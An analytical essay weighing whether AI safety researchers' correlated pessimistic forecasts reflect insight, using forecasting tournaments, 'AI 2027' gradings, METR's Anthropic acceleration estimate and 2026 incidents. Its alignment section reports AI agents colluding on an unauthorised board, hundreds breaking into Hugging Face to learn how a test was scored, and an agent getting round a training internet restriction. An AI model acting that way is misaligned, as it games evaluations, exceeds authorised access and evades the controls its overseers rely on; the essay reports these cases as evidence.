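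An examiner who has just read a student's brilliant first essay may mark the second too generously. Universities can prevent this by having a different examiner mark each essay. A survey could test for a similar effect by asking some safety researchers a single question, chosen at random, and others all five. If those who answer all five give more uniformly pessimistic answers, an overall attitude is probably spreading from one question to the next.

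This test would not remove a bias that researchers bring to every question, so a stricter version uses people from outside the group. Economists could estimate how quickly AI would transform production, political scientists how well governments would respond, and engineers how often ordinary safety methods fail. If the product of their figures were close to the group's estimate, that would be strong evidence of insight. The questions would need careful wording, because each figure in the product assumes that the earlier conditions hold. If one of those conditions is a sudden takeoff, for example, a political scientist who imagines AI arriving gradually over forty years would be answering a different question.

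Existing surveys have split up their questions for convenience, but nobody seems to have combined separate people's answers into an estimate of the impact of safety research. The tournament, for instance, gave each participant a random selection of its 45 shorter-term questions but required everyone to answer the ones about existential risk.

Heninger's exercise of building futures from randomly chosen answers could become an experiment. Random choice nearly always produces a mixture, and 82% of the time between three and six of the nine answers are gloomy. A writer might have to describe a world in which AGI arrives late but suddenly, learns human values easily but resists correction, and is subject to well-designed laws that nobody enforces. Safety researchers and outsiders could both write such futures, and readers who did not know the purpose of the experiment could rate them.

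A skilled writer can make almost anything sound plausible, so the ratings would mean little unless the same people also wrote some uniformly gloomy and uniformly hopeful futures for comparison. The writers' difficulties might be more informative than the ratings, because someone who cannot make a late but sudden AGI believable should be able to say what rules it out, and other people can then check that reason. Nobody seems to have published this experiment, although it would need only a few dozen volunteers.

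## Whether the clustered predictions have come true together

People can also test a cluster of opinions without recruiting volunteers, by waiting to see which ones turn out to be correct. The group should be right about nearly every variable if it has real insight, but its record should be mixed if its answers come from a mood or a wish to matter, because those answers would be right only where the facts happen to agree.

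Few people in AI safety attached dates or numbers to their opinions, which makes it hard to check whether the clustered predictions have come true together. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) did so in *AI 2027*, which sets out their scenario period by period. Most of the other statements in the table come from the 2019 interviews.

| Impact variable | More worried side | More relaxed side |
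|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025): 2027 is the single likeliest year for AGI, though their medians are later | Hanson (2019): human-level AI is at least a century away |
| Takeoff speed | MIRI, in Bergal's impression (2020): fast and possibly discontinuous | All five interviewees (2019): gradual |
| Alignment difficulty | Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025): methods of control fail as systems become superhuman | Shah (2019): AI fails in small ways first, and people learn from it |
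| Others' coping | MIRI, in Bergal's impression (2020): developers work around problems and redeploy | Shah, Gleave and Christiano (2019): developers fix problems as they come up |
| The group's own work | Early safety research can change the outcome | Hanson (2019): most of the work should wait |

### Speed of progress

Nobody has yet built an AI that can do everything people can do, so Hanson's estimate has not been proved wrong, but his reasons for it now look weak. He told AI Impacts that the boom of 2019 looked like earlier ones, in which demonstrations had impressed people just as much. He also said he would be very surprised if anyone with broad experience of AI thought the field was close to building such a system. Such people are now easy to find. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI says it is making strong progress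 towards a model that can do AI research by March 2028. OpenAI has an interest in announcing such progress, but results in mathematics are harder to dismiss. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the leading models as already superhuman at mathematics, and reports that an Anthropic mathematician claims to have used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

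Forecasters who gave numerical predictions mostly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for four measures of AI progress from its 2022 tournament. On average, superforecasters had assigned a 9.7% probability to what happened, and domain experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had put the chance of that at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%. The institute has since said that the median expert still seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

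The AI specialists were more worried than the superforecasters and less wrong, which seems to support the worried cluster, but specialists may simply tend to expect rapid progress in their own subject, and AI did progress rapidly. On the same tournament's questions about climate technology, the climate specialists did worse than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it actually cost $7.50. The specialists also expected machines to capture sixty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did, while the superforecasters expected about thirty times the actual amount.

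Across all 38 questions with known answers, participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with how high they estimated the long-term risks to be. This is only weak evidence against the idea that worried people are better forecasters in general, because participants with more insight had little chance to score better on these questions. Many concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

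Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a 2025 survey of a group much closer to the AI safety community. The AI Digest, which ran the survey, recruited most of the 421 respondents through its newsletter and social media. Half expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. They made these forecasts for the end of 2025:

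| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Score on Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| OpenAI raises its rating of the risk that AI helps people make biological and similar weapons to "high" | 30% likely | It did |
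| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

A general factor of doom should have made these people expect too much danger and too little public concern. On the last two questions, they expected too little danger and too much public concern. Some also underestimated the hacking score because they thought companies would be reluctant to publish a high one, so their low opinion of the companies led them to expect less progress. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. With only a dozen or so questions, the evidence isn't conclusive, but the errors don't seem to come from one gloomy attitude.

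The AI Futures Project has also graded its own scenario, "AI 2027". *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), published early that year, put progress on measurable quantities at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, for instance, below the predicted 85%, but OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The overall figure depends on the method. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of the fifteen concern computing power, which the group thought deserved less weight. The group had also published a graph that contained an error. On one measure of coding ability, progress was at 66% of the pace on that graph, but at 104% of the pace the group's forecasting model had actually implied.

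At 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. The scenario's forecasters lengthened their own timelines during 2025, then shortened them again. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

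Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at the company. The researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI itself caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put AI's contribution to its own development five months ahead of "AI 2027". Less than three months earlier, the chance of such an acceleration had been below 4% even under Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of theirs.

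Others in AI safety had also expected less acceleration. The blogger Zvi, who follows the field closely, writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team did not anticipate substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If a wish to matter had shortened everyone's timelines, nearly all their errors should have been overestimates of the pace of progress. "AI 2027" instead overestimated the pace for 2025 and apparently underestimated it for 2026.

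METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast is uncertain. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR also acknowledged two limitations. Its index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the period used for comparison. OpenAI used a similar measure and found only a small increase in its own rate of progress, and Mother Jones points out that OpenAI published richer data.

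Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions by arguing that the details would show other developers how to go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Jessica Taylor distrusted the same argument for secrecy in 2019, and outsiders still cannot check it.

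Several well-known forecasters shortened their timelines within days of the METR report, but this adds little evidence beyond the report. They were reacting to one estimate, and most of them could not see its basis. If that estimate is too high, it will have made all their dates too early. The forecasters also belong to a small community. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and issued one of the starkest warnings, is married to Christiano, who issued another.

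The longer record of individual forecasters is also uneven. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote an essay about what 2026 would look like. *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) calls it "frighteningly accurate". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, whose author helped write that scenario, lists some mistakes. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 instead of 2025, the United States restricted chip exports to China about a year and a half earlier than Kokotajlo expected, and the rise in AI-generated propaganda he predicted did not happen. So he underestimated how soon the technology and one government's response to it would arrive, and overestimated one of the harms.

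People remember Kokotajlo's essay because its predictions did well. *2025 in AI predictions* collects some bold forecasts that failed, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but the Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, so if Anthropic's proof holds up, he was wrong by less than a year.

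### Suddenness

AI has so far improved without any single enormous jump. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index, on which the best model scored about 126 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship). By Epoch's account, the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Since then it has risen by a fairly steady 14 to 16 points a year.

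METR's best-known measure is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. That length was three and a half minutes for GPT-4, about three and a half hours for GPT-5, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in early 2026. Whether this growth is gradual depends partly on whether one looks at the rate or the hours added. Task length has doubled every three or four months since 2024, which is a steady rate, but each doubling adds more hours than all the earlier ones combined.

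Both measures have serious limits. METR's set of tasks contains too few long ones, so METR calls its results above 16 hours unreliable, and that is the range where suddenness would begin to matter. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added that nobody knows what task length would correspond to automating a programmer's whole job, or whether any finite length would. Epoch's index mostly reflects models that the public can use. Zvi thought that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have argued that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one step at Mythos. In his view, the acceleration showed clearly only when METR added Anthropic's unreleased models.

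In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects more broadly that benchmarks need tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, which favours tidy problems over messy ones. Using data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI, he argues that models can manage only much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart implies. He also says that, at an 80% success rate, the length of tasks AI could handle inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than "AI 2027" or an extension of METR's trend would predict. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, so he could not test his argument at the company where METR found the acceleration.

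The 2019 optimists were therefore right that AI would approach its present level gradually. But takeoff speed concerns what happens from roughly human level onwards, and on most definitions AI has not reached that level. "AI 2027" also predicted continuous progress, but expected it to accelerate. If METR is right about Anthropic, that acceleration may have begun, but on OpenAI's figures it hardly has.

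Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff in 2018 and was one of AI Impacts' optimists in 2019. But in November 2026, Christiano, now a member of OpenAI's board, said in a personal capacity that there was "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants developers to pause. Christiano could have changed his mind about the danger without giving up his belief in continuous progress, because a smooth exponential curve can also leave people too little time to react. Zvi agreed that timelines should shorten, but he put the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting.

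### Alignment difficulty

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of about 1,200 AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR's investigators found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them had joined in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. Mother Jones treats the attack as a prominent example of a wider tendency in AI models to put a good score ahead of what their designers want.

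In September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what its users had authorised.

The developers' usual methods clearly did not make the most capable models of 2026 reliable. This doesn't favour one cluster much, because both sides of the 2025 workshop had agreed that alignment was unsolved and that models would remain misaligned. "AI 2027" was, if anything, slightly too optimistic. In its scenario, AI products in late 2025 no longer produced incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. When the AI 2027 team graded the scenario, they mentioned a possible counterexample from that year, in which Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had typed.

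The order of events favours the optimists. One of Heninger's nine questions was whether simple alignment failures would come before catastrophic ones, and Shah's optimism depended heavily on the answer being yes. Several simple failures have now happened in public, and none was catastrophic. Anyone who was pessimistic on all nine questions in 2022 would have answered no to this one, and so would have been wrong about at least one.

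There is also some evidence that AI can help with the repairs. In an Anthropic study from August 2026, automated researchers mitigated ten failures. But they were told which failures to work on, and all ten were in current models. The study doesn't show that the same approach would work on the failures pessimists worry about most, which are those nobody has noticed in systems more capable than the people checking them.

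One reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* remarked that nobody can grade the claim that a model was aligned until something goes seriously wrong. A single disaster could therefore show that alignment was as hard as the pessimists thought, while years without one would only gradually make the optimists' view more credible.

### How others have responded

Bergal thought a major point of disagreement was whether developers would stop and correct a faulty system or work around the fault and redeploy. She suggested looking for cases in which people had fixed software at the expense of short-term profits. There were several in 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got round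 a restriction on internet access during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then announced a pause in all other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra presumably cost the company revenue as well.

The optimists were right that developers would stop when something visibly went wrong, but it is less clear that the developers fixed the underlying problem. The September incident came about three weeks after OpenAI had restarted its largest run, so the safeguards it had added by then were not enough. In late November, Zvi noted in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company had corrected the fault in version 6.1 or only made it less visible, which is the kind of question the two sides disagreed about in 2019.

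Competition also limits what a well-meaning company does. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed. METR's researchers were inside Anthropic at the time, and their estimate of doubled speed applies to October. Amodei may have been sincere, since he was asking for a slowdown that everyone would join, but Anthropic had not slowed down on its own.

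Governments have acted, but most of the measures are voluntary or not yet in force. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord that commits the companies to internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it. New York's law on the most advanced models takes effect in January 2027. The European Union, by contrast, has postponed its rules for high-risk AI until December 2027 and August 2028. Mother Jones pointed out that METR's access to Anthropic still depended on the company's permission. In 2019 Hanson expected people to see concrete signs of trouble before it was too late. They have seen some, and governments have done more than a prediction of complete indifference would imply, but much less than impose binding rules on the whole industry.

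Shah and Christiano both said in 2019 that they might change their minds if they saw how the relevant institutions handled problems. Christiano has since seen some of this from inside one of those institutions, and he wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. He had expected people to deal with most problems as they arose, so his opinion carries more weight here than that of someone who always expected the worst. Still, METR's findings also influenced the debate he was part of, and he may have changed his mind mainly about speed.

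### What a small group has changed

Safety researchers' own influence is the hardest variable to score, because it depends on what would have happened without them. The journalist Dylan Matthews went to an effective altruism conference in 2015 and wrote afterwards that he worried speculation about AI was distracting the movement from poverty and animal welfare. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) says he was plainly wrong. Three of the people he met at the conference were Chris Olah, who more or less founded the study of what goes on inside neural networks and later co-founded Anthropic; Amanda Askell, who now shapes Claude's character; and Buck Shlegeris, who founded Redwood Research.

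Matthews had assumed that if AI were so important, mainstream scientists, insurers and banks would already have been preparing for it. He concluded that such institutions are worse at prediction than he had thought, or less interested in it. He also cites later forecasts from the same circles, such as a 2024 prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026. By April 2026 it was on course for $650–700 billion. Matthews now works for Coefficient Giving, the AI safety funder, so he has some stake in the answer. But he did not have to publicise his mistake, and he still doubts some of the group's predictions, such as economic growth of 30% a year.

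One reader of the essay accepted that AI safety people had been right about the technology, but doubted that they had changed anything. He argued that films such as *The Terminator* had already made the danger familiar, and that companies would have studied the insides of their models anyway because customers don't want a black box. He could not name a breakthrough in alignment from MIRI or Redwood. Defenders listed government safety institutes, independent evaluators, training programmes, and Redwood's work on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned. Another reader objected that these are intermediate steps and that the sceptic had asked about results. One defender replied that AI has not yet been powerful enough to cause a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one.

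One participant offered some data on whether companies would have done the research anyway. In a rough count of citations to papers on interpretability, Olah's field, Anthropic and Google DeepMind came well ahead of OpenAI, which came far ahead of the rest. If customer demand were the main cause, companies with similar customers would probably do similar amounts of this research. The difference suggests that it matters who works at a company and what they care about, though the count doesn't measure whether the research has made anyone safer.

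The influence may also have been harmful. Another reader suggested that early talk about AI risk helped to start the race, because it interested future company leaders in the technology, introduced DeepMind's founders to one another and encouraged the creation of OpenAI. *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, by henryaj, answers Matthews under the subtitle "When the prophecy is wrong-making". If the early talk did have this effect, the group may have had an enormous impact, but the opposite of the one it intended. The effect is hard to judge in the case of Anthropic, which people from these circles helped to found. It now funds a good deal of safety research, but it may also be the company where AI is accelerating fastest.

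### What success on speed implies about the rest

Matthews says that he now trusts this community much more. Being right when nearly everyone else was wrong is a reason for more trust, and a simple example shows how much. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the group has general insight and is right on each question 90% of the time, or that its answers come from a shared mood and are right half the time. Before seeing any results, that person should give each of the group's opinions a 70% chance of being right. Once the group turns out to be right about speed, the chance that it has general insight rises from 50% to 64%, but the chance that its next opinion is right rises only to 76%.

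Even that may be too generous, because the group might be good at extending trends in computing without being especially good at judging legislatures. Its success in predicting speed would then not be evidence for its opinion of governments. Matthews also chose to trust this group after seeing the result, which makes luck harder to rule out. Many small groups have made startling predictions about technology, and he mentions the Extropians, an earlier circle of futurists who had some bad failures.

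One reader wanted to extend the same trust to people who think AI systems may be conscious, but a good forecast of how quickly machines would improve is hardly evidence about which of them can feel anything. Matthews was more careful, pointing out that the people he had underestimated in 2015 disagreed about how dangerous AI was and what to do about it, and were united mainly by taking seriously the idea that it might become very important very soon.

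Short timelines are a reason to be more pessimistic about how others will cope, but they would be just as good a reason if Hanson had predicted them.

By December 2026, the worried cluster's predictions about the speed of AI progress had proved clearly more accurate than Hanson's. The optimists had correctly predicted that progress would be gradual up to that point and that small failures would come before large ones. The response to those failures partly matched each side's predictions. Nobody yet knew how fast AI would improve beyond human level, whether people could align systems more capable than themselves, or whether safety research had made a disaster any less likely.

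Some of this may become clearer soon, because a sceptic's *My AI Predictions for 2027* covers the same year as "AI 2027". It predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself. The two forecasts differ on several variables at once, which is rare. But "scary" and "meaningfully" are vague, and the two sides could already disagree about whether 700 agents breaking into a company, or a developer moving twice as fast with AI's help, should count.
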